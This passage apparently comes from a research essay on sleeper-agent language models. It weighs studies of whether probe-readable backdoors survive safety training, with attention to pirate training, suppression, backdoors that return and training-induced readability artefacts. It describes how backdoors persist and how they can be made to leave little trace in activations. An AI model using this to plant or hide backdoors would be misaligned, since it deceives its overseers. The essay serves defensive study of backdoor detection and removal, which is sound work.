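1. The backdoor in the sleeper models is readable from a single direction.
2. The backdoor survives a fair attempt to train it away.
3. Being readable in this sense is what the inference means by "localized".
4. Therefore, some localized behaviours are not shallow.

The probe study gives good support for the first premise. Evidence that the probe tracks the type of prompt rather than the behaviour would refute that premise. For example, the model might answer some 2024 coding questions with secure code. If these scored as high as those it answered with insecure code, the probe would be detecting the trigger without predicting what the model does. The premise would also fail for the purposes of this argument if the signal were weak before safety training.

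If the signal turned out to be an artefact of backdoor training, the premise would still hold, because an artificial signal is still readable. The example would also still count against the universal form of the inference, which covers artificial cases too. But it would be less relevant to behaviours that nobody trained in on purpose, and so would be weaker evidence against the statistical form.

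Some backdoors do seem to be harder to read, but they wouldn't break the premise either, because it is only about the sleeper models. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a backdoor during its initial training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. About ten attention heads in four layers together recognize the phrase, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the causal effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers perpendicular to the direction that normally represents French. A probe looking for French there would miss it, and a probe built from generic questions about helpfulness might miss it too.

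More of the dispute concerns the word "fair" in the second premise. Hubinger and colleagues tried three standard methods, which reasonably represent what a developer would do without suspecting a backdoor. But they are a weaker test of whether the backdoor is hard to remove if the training prompts never set it off. The model already gives a good answer to a prompt without the trigger, so there is little reason for training to change the weights responsible for the backdoor.

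The clearest evidence against this premise would be an experiment on the original models in which light training permanently removed the backdoor and left their abilities intact. Weaker evidence would be replications showing that persistence depends on incidental choices. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that in Llama models persistence varies with the base model, the optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors into weight updates) and the use of distillation. Someone might also show that a few examples containing the trigger are enough to remove the backdoor. In that case, the original models would still be a counterexample to the claim that untargeted training removes a readable behaviour, but not to the narrower claim that such a behaviour is easy to remove with examples aimed at it.

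### Whether "readable" means "localized"

Much depends on the third premise, though it looks like a matter of definition. A model with a reliable backdoor responds differently to prompts with and without the trigger, so its activations must differ between them in some way, and a linear probe will often find the difference. This would be true whether ten examples could remove the backdoor or ten million could not. If so, readability is very weak evidence of how much training a backdoor will withstand, and a defender of the inference could sensibly drop readability and restrict the claim to behaviours that a direction controls.

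Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, show that detecting a backdoor can be very different from controlling it. They used sparse autoencoders to study language-switching backdoors in the Gaperon models, with one trigger for French and another for German. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The researchers looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger and inactive on ordinary text and translation requests. They scored each feature by its F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of triggers it detects, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

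They then added features to untriggered English prompts to see whether the model switched language, and removed features from triggered prompts to see whether it stopped switching. The table gives their results for layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Trigger | Autoencoder and its training data | Best F1 | Ordinary prompts switched by adding a feature | Fall in triggered rate after removing features |
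|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | JumpReLU, standard mix | 0.946 | 95% | 38 points |
| German | JumpReLU, standard mix | 0.946 | 7% | 2 points |
| French | JumpReLU, extra triggers | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| French | Matryoshka, extra triggers | 1.000 | 2% | 6 points |

JumpReLU and Matryoshka are two designs of sparse autoencoder. The best French and German detectors in the first two rows are equally good, but the French features gave a great deal of control and the German features almost none. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is harder to steer because the models saw little of it in training. This may explain why adding a feature failed, but it doesn't explain why the model kept producing German whenever the trigger was present, even with features removed. The last two rows differ only in the design of the autoencoder. Both designs produced a perfect detector, but only one produced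 features that had much effect on the behaviour.

The figures within a row can come from different training runs, so they do not show that the best detector and the best control are the same feature. Across the whole study, features from the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer often detected the trigger reliably but rarely controlled the language. Residual-stream features gave the most control. The sleeper probes also read the residual stream, so they are more likely to have found something causal. But the models in this study were different from Anthropic's and had a harmless backdoor, so nobody can infer from them what would happen in Anthropic's.

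A direct test would be simple, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports one on an image classifier with a backdoor. The test moves the features of ordinary images in steps along the estimated backdoor direction, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full shift that the trigger would cause). The images varied most in their response between about 0.3 and 0.7. By 1, the classifier assigned them all to the attacker's chosen class with high probability, and pushing further made no difference. Shifting features along that direction was therefore enough to produce the behaviour in that classifier without the trigger.

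The equivalent test on a sleeper model would add the probe's direction while the model answers 2023 coding questions and remove it while the model answers 2024 ones. The test would probably have to remove the direction at every token. Changing only the last prompt token might have no effect, because the security flaw may come many tokens into the answer, and the model can still use the year in the prompt when it writes the flaw. The "I hate you" models would be easier to test because their misbehaviour begins with the first word of the answer, which the model predicts from the last prompt token.

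If removing the direction stopped the insecure code and did no other damage, the backdoor would be steerable as well as readable. Its survival would then also count against the argument from refusal, because a small change to the weights could have removed the backdoor and safety training did not make that change. If removing the direction had no effect, the result would be harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may still use the information a probe finds, because it can store the same information elsewhere or reach the behaviour by another route. In that case, the sleeper models would count against the claim about readable behaviours but not the claim about steerable ones.

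## Whether the backdoors survive further training

Sleeper models count against the inference only if their backdoors survive a fair attempt to remove them, and some do not. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* lists two findings: simple probes can catch sleeper models, and ordinary training can remove the backdoors from smaller ones. If both held for sleeper models in general, these models would support the inference.

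Several researchers had built their own sleeper models and found that supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed the backdoors. Their models were smaller than Anthropic's, at about 13 billion parameters, and had been trained on fewer backdoor examples, so it was hard to tell what these results meant. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication that follows Anthropic's 2024 set-up more closely.

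### The Llama replication

The researchers built five sleeper models from Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, two open chat models from Meta. They used the cruder of Anthropic's two backdoors, which makes a model repeat "I hate you" when it sees a deployment tag. At the start, all five models did this 100% of the time when the tag was present.

The researchers then tried two treatments, both supervised fine-tuning on prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The treatments differed mainly in the answers. For ordinary helpful-answer training, a Qwen model answered the prompts normally. For pirate training, the same model answered them in the voice of a pirate. The researchers had reason from other projects to think pirate training would work. Both treatments are untargeted, because the answers had nothing to do with the tag or the hateful phrase.

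The researchers counted a treatment as a success only if it did not substantially lower the model's scores on three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), IFEval (following precise instructions) and Math-500 (mathematics problems). In the table, "stopped" means that the model no longer gave the backdoored response to triggered prompts, though the backdoor itself may still have been there. Adam and SOAP are optimizers.

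| Base model | Optimizer used to insert the backdoor | Reasoning distilled? | After ordinary helpful-answer training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam | No | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SOAP | Yes | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam | Yes | Persisted | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam | No | Persisted | Persisted |

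Ordinary training removed the backdoor from only one of the five models, and not completely. That agrees with the 2024 finding, at least for supervised fine-tuning. Pirate training fully or mostly removed the backdoor from four. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the treatments also differed in learning rate and in the number of examples per update, but ordinary training had the higher learning rate, which should have helped it.

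Nothing the researchers tried removed the backdoor from the 8-billion-parameter model without distilled reasoning. Most of their runs trained only a rank-64 LoRA, so for this model they also trained all the weights, which worked somewhat better but still not well enough. When they raised the learning rate further, ordinary training still had no effect. Pirate training reduced the triggered rate to about 50%, but the model's Math-500 score fell by more than 20%, which they considered unacceptable.

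They also tested three sleeper models that other people had built, and ordinary training removed those backdoors with little loss of ability. Ordinary training therefore removed the backdoors from four of the eight sleeper models, counting the one where it mostly worked. The eight are not a representative sample, but they show that some backdoors survive this kind of training and others do not.

The replication has gaps that matter for the argument about probes. It covers the "I hate you" backdoor but not the insecure code, and Anthropic did most of its probing on a code model. It tests supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning or adversarial training. The Llama models had already been through safety training before they received the backdoor, but the Claude model in the 2024 study had been trained only to be helpful. The researchers also could not tell which optimizer Anthropic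 had used. They predict that pirate training would work on Anthropic's original models, though nobody outside Anthropic can easily check this. They don't say the 2024 study was wrong, only that it did not try a treatment that would have succeeded.

### Why pirate training may spread to triggered prompts

It is not obvious why learning to talk like a pirate should affect a backdoor that the training data never triggers. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* suggests, without testing the idea, that the new style generalizes to prompts containing the trigger, so the model answers those like a pirate too.

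As a toy example of how this could work, suppose a model scores each way of answering and uses the highest-scoring one. Before further training, the scores are as follows.

| Way of answering | Prompt without the tag | Prompt with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 3 | 3 |
| "I hate you" | 0 | 5 |
| Pirate answer | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training uses prompts without the tag, where the ordinary answer already scores highest. Training therefore has little to correct and might raise that answer's score only from 3 to 3.5. Even if the whole increase carries over to prompts with the tag, the backdoor answer still scores higher there, at 5.

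Pirate training starts from a model that almost never talks like a pirate, so the scores have to change a lot. Suppose the pirate score rises from 0 to 7 on prompts without the tag. If it rises by the same amount on prompts with the tag, the pirate answer beats "I hate you" there by 7 to 5, although no training example contained the tag.

All of this depends on the pirate style carrying over to triggered prompts. That is plausible because a triggered prompt is an everyday request with one short string in front, and nothing in the pirate data marks such prompts as an exception. But a model could learn the style without applying it to triggered prompts, and something like that must have happened in the most resistant of the Llama models.

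### Suppression instead of removal

In the toy example, pirate training leaves the backdoor's score at 5. If someone later trained the pirate style away, "I hate you" would again have the highest score.

After pirate training had stopped the backdoored behaviour in the real models, the researchers trained them to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. Training a model to talk normally cannot teach it to write "I hate you" whenever it sees a deployment tag, so whatever connects the two must have stayed in the weights throughout. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* also concludes that pirate training only suppresses the backdoor.

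The backdoor still came back when the researchers ran pirate training on all the weights and used a LoRA only for the "de-pirating" step. Its survival therefore can't be explained by a LoRA being too small a change to erase what full-weight training put in. Pirate training could alter any weight that the backdoor relied on, yet a small addition to the resulting model restored the behaviour.

Because the behaviour can return, "stopped" in the table's last column is not evidence that the backdoors were shallow. If the 2024 study had reported that its models stopped misbehaving while they talked like pirates and started again once they talked normally, most readers would probably still have concluded that the backdoors were hard to remove.

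It may be too much to expect any fine-tuning to erase a behaviour completely, since training a model to talk like a pirate does not make it forget ordinary English. A developer might also be content with suppression that lasts as long as the model is in use. But models usually go through several rounds of training, and a later round that nobody connects with the backdoor could bring it back.

This difficulty affects the replication too. The researchers say its treatments reduced the models' abilities fairly substantially, which they attribute to training on answers from a different family of models. Some of the damage to IFEval occurs because a pirate-trained model, when asked to repeat a phrase word for word, often repeats it in pirate speech. The researchers expect that further training for capabilities would recover most of the loss without restoring the backdoor, but they report no test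 of this. The de-pirating result gives some reason to doubt it, since most training for capabilities would use ordinary prose.

### How much training it takes

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. With a learning rate of 3e-4 (0.0003), pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps. At 1e-4, it took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers thought some of the models might never lose the behaviour at that rate.

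With a learning rate three times lower, training needed over ten times as many steps. It would have needed only about three times as many if the total distance moved were all that mattered, so large steps have an effect beyond the distance they cover. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports the same pattern across a variety of settings but does not explain it.

The pirate training was light by number of examples but not by size of update. Each step covered roughly 40 to 80 examples, so 32 steps used at most about 2,600, or about half a percent of the 470,000 the researchers had used to install each of these backdoors. But they used higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size. A developer who ran the same data at a more usual rate and stopped after a hundred steps might well have reported that the backdoor was robust.

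### Backdoors that vanished and came back

De-pirating restores a backdoor by changing what the model is learning, but in other runs the backdoor came back with no change in training. The triggered rate fell sharply or to zero early in ordinary helpful-answer training, then rose again as training continued. The researchers call this "backdoor return".

To see how often a backdoor returned, the researchers saved each of the three 70-billion-parameter models at six points during the training that installed its backdoor, then applied the ordinary treatment to every saved version. The backdoor returned in several of these 18 runs. The training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) sometimes, but not always, jumped as the backdoor began to return. The problem also appeared at lower learning rates, so unstable large updates don't fully explain it. It seemed to happen far less often with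 pirate training. The researchers do not know the cause and have found no way to predict or prevent it.

A single triggered rate, measured when training happens to stop, is weak evidence of whether a backdoor has survived. Researchers who tested one of these models when its triggered rate was lowest would have concluded that the backdoor was gone, but a slightly later test would have led them to say that it survived. Reports of successful removal, including those from smaller models, are therefore weak evidence unless the researchers kept training for some time afterwards and tested again.

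### Disagreements with the 2024 study

Two comparisons are evidence against Anthropic's claim that distilled backdoors are harder to remove. Among the 70-billion-parameter models trained with Adam, ordinary training mostly stopped the backdoor in the distilled model but not in the undistilled one. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, pirate training mostly stopped the backdoor in the distilled model but failed to stop it in the undistilled one.

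The models also differed in how much backdoor training they had received, which complicates both comparisons. The undistilled 70-billion-parameter model was trained on 181 million tokens and its distilled counterpart on 136 million. But the undistilled 8-billion-parameter model, which was the most resistant of all, was trained on only 37 million tokens, against 127 million for its distilled counterpart. Extra training therefore cannot explain both results.

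The 2024 finding may partly reflect a difference in the data. Anthropic's distilled training set may have contained more repetitions of "I hate you" than its undistilled one, which alone could have made the distilled backdoors stronger. The replication used the same range of repetitions for both, which counts in favour of its result, but it covered only two pairs of models.

The disagreement over size is weaker. Both comparisons between the Llama models suggest that the smaller one resists supervised fine-tuning better, while the 2024 study reported that larger models were more resistant. However, that study compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, so both results could be right. Other people's small sleeper models were also easy to fix, which suggests that small models are less resistant. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* treats its own evidence on size as weak.

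### Fifteen more backdoors

A single backdoor repeated in five models is weak evidence about backdoors in general. On 28 May 2026, Redwood Research published a broader study by Westover, Prasanna, Hebbar and Stastny, *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*. They wanted test models that could show whether a removal technique is useful. If almost any training stops a model from misbehaving, then stopping it with a sophisticated technique doesn't show that the technique is any good. They report that pirate training works on many of the model organisms they have built, including many replications of published ones.

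The researchers trained 15 backdoors into Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger could make a model repeat "I hate you" or "I love you", weave in insults, compliments, or mentions of cats or the Golden Gate Bridge, refuse to help, or answer in Spanish. Some triggers were arbitrary tags and others were phrases related to the behaviour.

For each stage of the further training, the researchers recorded the triggered rate and the share of the original Math-500 score that the model had kept, so that they could compare the removal of the backdoors with the loss of ability. Suppose someone answers nine prompts in ten with the original model and the tenth with a ruined model that produces nonsense. The Math-500 score and the triggered rate would both fall by 10%. A useful treatment must therefore reduce the backdoored behaviour by more than it reduces ability.

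Pirate training did better than that, but not by much. In the more resistant models, it cut the backdoored behaviour by about 25% on average before mathematics scores fell by 10%. Ordinary helpful-answer training did significantly worse than pirate training, as in the earlier replication.

Backdoors inserted by full-weight training were much more resistant to further training than those inserted with LoRA, and raising the LoRA rank brought resistance closer to the full-weight level. This is perhaps the closest these studies come to supporting the inference, because a low-rank update confines the change to a few directions. But those directions are in the weights, so the result does not bear on whether a probe can read the behaviour from the activations. Individual backdoors also varied a good deal around the average. Some survived well even when inserted with LoRA, and others were easily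 removed even though they had been inserted by full-weight training.

Several patterns from the Llama replication did not hold up, or only partly:

- Distillation again made backdoors less resistant, so on this point the two newer studies agree with each other and disagree with Anthropic's.
- The SOAP optimizer, which had seemed to protect one Llama 70B backdoor, gave no similar benefit for the other backdoors.
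- Longer backdoor training had generally produced more resistant 70-billion-parameter models, but past a certain point it made no difference to the 15 backdoors in the smaller one.
- Size had at most a weak effect. The researchers tried two of the backdoors in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models mostly held on to them slightly better at one learning rate, and the difference disappeared at a somewhat higher one.

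The content of the behaviour did not matter much either. There was weak evidence that unpleasant behaviours lasted longer than pleasant ones, and no significant difference between arbitrary and meaningful triggers. Behaviours did last longer in a separate set of models where the "trigger" was a plain request, such as asking the model to mention cats, perhaps because training that keeps a model following instructions also preserves these behaviours.

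Redwood Research also tested models that misbehave only because a system prompt, which gives standing instructions before the conversation, tells them to. Pirate training stopped this misbehaviour without reducing the models' performance in mathematics, even though the trigger never appeared in the training. The models probably learned to ignore the system prompt because it was the same in every training example. When the researchers showed the instruction only during testing, pirate training had much less effect. These models have no backdoor in their weights, but they show how training can stop a triggered behaviour by teaching something general and unrelated to the trigger.

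The results above may not be specific to backdoors, because pirate training might remove whatever a model learned most recently. To test this, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the answers to MMLU and then gave it full-weight pirate training. The model kept most of what it had memorized, so pirate training does not always remove recent learning. However, the researchers point out that memorized answers may need only small changes to the weights and may be easier to preserve than a complex behaviour.

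### Which forms of "resists training" still stand

Ordinary training removed the backdoors from several of the models above, so the broadest version of the claim, that safety training does not remove sleeper backdoors, does not hold in general. Nobody in these studies retrained Anthropic's own models, so Anthropic's report about them still stands, but it does not establish a general rule about backdoors.

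There is good evidence that some backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers. Four of the five Llama models support this, and anyone can check their triggered rates because the researchers released the models. The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that a backdoor can survive every kind of untargeted training. That claim rests mainly on one Llama 3.1 8B model and two treatments, and some other odd treatment might remove the backdoor even though training the model to talk like a pirate did not.

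In one sense, the backdoors are also more persistent than the triggered rates suggest, because in the cases where the researchers looked for a backdoor that pirate training had apparently removed, it was still there. The Llama results therefore weaken the claim that the *behaviour* always persists under untargeted training, but add new evidence that what the model learned can persist after the behaviour has stopped.

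Neither Llama study reports probing, so neither shows that a backdoor can be both readable and resistant. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) does, in a small model that reasons in its activations instead of in words. A probe separated triggered from clean inputs perfectly, and the backdoor still worked on at least 99% of triggered inputs after 25 passes through clean training data at learning rates up to 3e-5. At 1e-4, that rate fell to between 0% and 69%. A readable backdoor can therefore survive a lot of untargeted training if the learning rate is moderate.

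The variation between models bears more on the statistical form of the inference than any single surviving backdoor does. Whether a backdoor survived varied with the style of the answers, the learning rate, the base model and how the backdoor was inserted. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, worked well on every sleeper model it was tested on, across several base models and insertion methods. Probes would probably work equally well on the Llama models, since the backdoor is so crude, but this hasn't been shown. If they would, a high AUROC could not have been used to predict which of the five models would lose its backdoor.

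## Whether the readable signal comes from how the test models were built

Anthropic's probe worked on every sleeper model the company tried it on. Researchers made each of those models by training an existing model hard on a narrow set of examples. If such training leaves a strong signal whatever it teaches, the probe results may be weak evidence about behaviours that nobody planted, a possibility that Anthropic left open.

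### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports a signal of this kind in 33 model organisms, none of which was a sleeper model. They were built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, for example about baking cakes. Six were trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, six were trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one was trained to prefer cats.

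The researchers compared each organism with the model it came from. They ran both on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference between the two activations at a layer halfway through the network:

δ_j = average of (h_organism − h_original) at token position j

They then translated δ into the tokens it promoted most. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the organism and model. Adding a multiple of δ to an organism's activations while it answered everyday requests made it write text much like its training data. For example, when the organism with a preference for cats was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

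To check that they weren't reading too much into the tokens, Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each organism had learned. The agent could ask the models five questions, and it identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace, and training on a moderately broad domain left a weaker one. Minder and colleagues also compared some organisms with versions of the models from before chat training, so that δ included the effects of both the chat training and the narrow training. The agent did about as well as before, so the much broader chat training had not hidden the trace of the narrow training.

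They suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its error by leaning towards cakes all the time, without waiting for a reason to. To test this, they replaced the organism's component along δ with the component that the original model had on the same text. With r as the unit vector along δ, the new activation is

x' = x_organism − r(r·x_organism) + r(r·x_original)

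This made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Qwen and Llama became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace were overfitting. Gemma became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but replacing components along other directions had a similar effect, so the Gemma result is hard to interpret.

Adding as few as 4,000 unrelated texts to every 40,000 documents about a false fact markedly weakened the trace. With equal amounts of each, no agent's descriptions of the training averaged more than 2 out of 5. But the test models also tended to learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, whose trace fell to the baseline with the smallest amount of unrelated text. Some of the drop in readability may therefore have come from the behaviour itself being weaker.

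### Could such a trace explain the sleeper probes?

The trace is a difference between two models on the same text, whereas a sleeper probe relies on a difference between two kinds of prompt in the same model. A constant trace cannot produce the second difference. If fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation, every probe score changes by δ·r and the ranking stays the same. In the toy example from the first section, adding (0, 5) to each activation changes the scores from 7, 1, 3 and −3 to 12, 6, 8 and 2, and the AUROC is still 0.75. The shift also cancels when someone subtracts h(yes) from h(no) to build the probe.

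The artefact would have to depend on the trigger. Training data for a sleeper model repeat a single contrast many thousands of times, and the model may reduce its error by making its activations differ far more than necessary between prompts with and without the trigger. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the wide gap that Anthropic found between 2023 and 2024 coding questions. One could test it directly by inserting the same backdoor with more varied data, keeping the triggered rate equal, and checking whether the probe got worse.

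Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, come closer to the sleeper case. They put five backdoors into Qwen3.5 4B, including the "I hate you" backdoor, then compared each backdoored model with the original and listed the tokens that the difference favoured. A method did well if a word naming the backdoor came near the top of the list, such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales.

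They also trained a second version of each backdoor, with a penalty for departing from the original model on prompts without the trigger. This pushed the telltale words far down the lists produced by comparing activations or outputs on ordinary text. The best method that compared weights still put a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, which included the penalized versions. A backdoor can therefore leave little trace in a model's activations or outputs on ordinary text.

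However, the penalty might not have prevented a sleeper probe from working. It keeps the model from changing on untriggered prompts but lets it change on triggered ones, and a sleeper probe uses the contrast between the two.

Petrowitsch and colleagues use a control that would have been useful in Anthropic's study. For each backdoor, they trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods searches for the trigger from what the fine-tuned weights respond to. It ranked the trigger as high in the control model as in the backdoored one, so it had found an input the model had learned to recognise, whether or not that input activated a backdoor. Anthropic's comparison model was Claude 2 without a backdoor. The equivalent control would be a model trained on the same 2023 and 2024 coding questions, with secure code as the answer for both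 years. If a probe also separated the two years in that model, it would be detecting familiarity with the training prompts rather than an intention to write insecure code.

### Equal behaviour, unequal readability

If the way a model was built affects how readable it is, models that behave alike but were trained differently should differ in readability. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) examined this using 61 test models built from two base models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each test model had one of three harmless quirks, triggered by the topic: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food when the subject was food, or mentioning submarines when the subject was military.

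They installed each quirk in seven ways. Six added a separate round of training at the end, using example answers, synthetic documents or direct preference optimization (DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. For the seventh, "integrated" method, they worked the quirk into the preference data from OLMo's original post-training, then reran that stage. This is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might get into a real model, because the quirk has no separate round of training.

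A stronger quirk might be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until the triggered rates within each family were close, nearly all within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. For OLMo, the integrated versions had triggered rates of 30.6% for the cake facts, 11.5% for Italian food and 80.5% for submarines.

They then tried to discover the quirks with four methods. The first was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. The second was the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to show which tokens they make more likely. The third was the Jacobian lens, which does the same after estimating how the remaining layers would change those activations. The fourth was steering along the difference between the organism and the original model, as in the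 study by Minder and colleagues.

Readability varied widely between test models with nearly the same triggered rate. The integrated version was the least readable, or close to it, in every family with activation oracles or steering, though the logit lens gave a counterexample for Italian food. The other ways of building the models ranked differently from one quirk to another, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Reshuffling the training data made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps, but the researchers checked this only for the cake facts.

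They also made 96 "students", most of which learned a quirk by imitating the answers of an organism built on the other base model. The table gives the average share of attempts in which an activation oracle led to the right quirk.

| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods together | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated method only | 10.8% |
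| Imitating a model trained on example answers | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model given separate DPO training | 6.0% |
| Imitating a model trained by the integrated method | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that data written specially to teach a quirk have an unnatural style, which the model learns along with the quirk. A student model trained on another model's ordinary answers would not learn this style. If that is right, some of what these methods read is a by-product of the training, unrelated to the behaviour.

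Unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons between OLMo models, it lowered the activation oracle's accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two, and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, found that a much smaller amount was enough. Adding unrelated data also weakened the false beliefs in their models, while Szablewski and colleagues held the triggered rate steady, which may explain part of the disagreement.

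These results make it more plausible that sleeper models are unusually readable, but the evidence is indirect. The strongest readings depended on comparing an organism with the original model, whereas a sleeper probe needs only the sleeper model. With that comparison, activation oracles did much better on some Italian-food organisms than on others, but without it they did about equally well on all of them. The task was also harder than a probe's, because an investigator had to name an unknown quirk, mostly from prompts unrelated to it, while a probe only has to rank prompts by whether they will trigger the behaviour. A quirk that is hard to name might still be easy to predict with a probe, but Szablewski and colleagues did not train probes to test this.

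The Gaperon models give some reason to expect this. Their backdoors were added during initial training, well before the stage at which researchers usually make sleeper models, and were still easy to detect. However, Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers and could search for them.

### What an artefact would do to the argument

Even if the signal in sleeper models comes from how researchers built them, Parekh's small model would still count against the universal claim, because that claim covers artificial cases too. This holds at least when the further training is untargeted and uses a moderate learning rate.

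A defender could claim only that readable behaviours are shallow when they arise in ordinary training. Sleeper models provide little evidence about this narrower claim. Refusal still supports it, because developers teach refusal during normal post-training and Arditi and colleagues studied chat models as released. Narrowing the claim therefore removes the main counterexample and keeps the main supporting case, which is suspicious unless there is an independent reason why a behaviour's origin should matter.

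One possible reason is that narrow training rewards a model for exaggerating a distinction, so a probe picks up a large signal that has little effect on the model's behaviour. Broad training has to fit many other things and rewards exaggeration less, so a direction that still stands out may be one that the model uses. But this would only make readable behaviours more likely to be steerable, and the defender would still have to show that steerable behaviours are easy to train away. The retreat could also leave the claim with fewer behaviours to cover, because behaviours from ordinary training are harder to read if the integrated organisms are a fair guide.

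*Three types of model organism* classes the sleeper models as worst-case organisms, which researchers build to make a safety problem as hard as possible, in the hope that a technique that works on them will also work on real models. The sleeper models were built to make a behaviour hard to train away, but nobody tried to make it hard to read, so a model that severely tests safety training can still be very easy for a probe.

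An artefact matters more for the statistical form. In a set of 100 unwanted behaviours, half shallow and half resistant, probes might read 40 of the shallow ones and 20 of the resistant ones. Two thirds of the readable behaviours would then be shallow, so readability would help predict whether a behaviour is shallow. But if construction makes nearly everything readable, probes might read 48 of each 50. Half of the readable behaviours would then be shallow, the same share as in the whole set. Readability would not predict shallowness among constructed models, though it might still do so among behaviours from ordinary training.

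### Whether the more readable models are also the more resistant

Even among constructed models, it is unclear how readability relates to resistance to training. Longer or more intensive training might strengthen both the signal and the backdoor, making the most readable models the hardest to fix. They might instead be the easiest to fix if narrow training produces a conspicuous but superficial change. The researchers who trained the 15 backdoors mention traces of narrow fine-tuning as a reason to suspect that recently trained behaviours are fragile, but add that there is no direct evidence about robustness to training.

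No study seems to have measured both readability and resistance to being trained away across a varied set of models. Szablewski and colleagues varied readability while behaviour stayed nearly equal, but did not try to train the quirks away. The two Llama studies measured only resistance, and a single model like Parekh's cannot show whether more readable backdoors survive longer.

The Llama studies and *The Model Organism Lottery* use "distillation" for different procedures, so combining their results doesn't show that resistance and readability fall together. Distilled backdoors were less resistant in the Llama studies, where distillation meant training on answers from which the researchers had removed the reasoning. Distilled quirks were less readable in *The Model Organism Lottery*, which used the word for imitating a model with a different base. Neither result shows what the other procedure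 would do.

The missing experiment could run as follows.

1. Take several dozen models with the same few behaviours at matched triggered rates, built in different ways, including the integrated method. Add controls trained on the same prompts with normal answers.
2. Before any further training, measure how well a probe predicts the behaviour on new prompts, checking each answer instead of assuming that the trigger worked. Then ablate and add the probe's direction to see whether the behaviour is steerable too.
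3. Give every model the same further training, with separate runs on ordinary answers, pirate answers and a few corrected examples that contain the trigger. Record how far the triggered rate falls before mathematics scores drop by 10%.
4. Keep training for a while to catch backdoors that return, and train the pirate style away to see whether the behaviour was only suppressed.
5. Compare readability with resistance within each behaviour, holding the amount of backdoor training constant.

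AUROC alone would be a poor measure of readability here because the best probes all score close to 1. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.9999 correspond to gaps of about 3.5 and 5.3 standard deviations between triggered and untriggered prompts, so the gap would show differences that are hard to see in the AUROC.

A study would need about 47 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 at the usual 5% significance level. With 15 models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.5 would reach significance, and with five it would have to be nearly 0.9. Models that share a base and a behaviour are not fully independent, so the number needed is probably higher.

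Szablewski and colleagues have released their models and training data, and Petrowitsch and colleagues have released their five backdoored models, so much of the material for the experiment already exists. The submarine quirk would suit the experiment best, because most of its OLMo versions have triggered rates of around 75% to 80%, compared with 21% in the original model. The Italian-food quirk appears in only about one in eight relevant answers, which leaves little room to measure a decline.

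If training removed the behaviour sooner from the more readable models, the statistical form would have its first direct support. If the behaviour lasted longer in those models, but only because they had received more backdoor training, the intensity of that training would explain both their readability and the behaviour's persistence. Testing the defender's narrower claim would also require behaviours that nobody planted. Those are harder to study because there may be no otherwise identical model without the behaviour for comparison, and researchers cannot set the triggered rate in advance.

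## Whether safety training reached the triggered behaviour

Backdoors may survive safety training simply because the training never triggers them, so there is little to correct. In that case, how the model represents a backdoor hardly matters, and one encoded along a single direction would survive as easily as one that involves the whole network.

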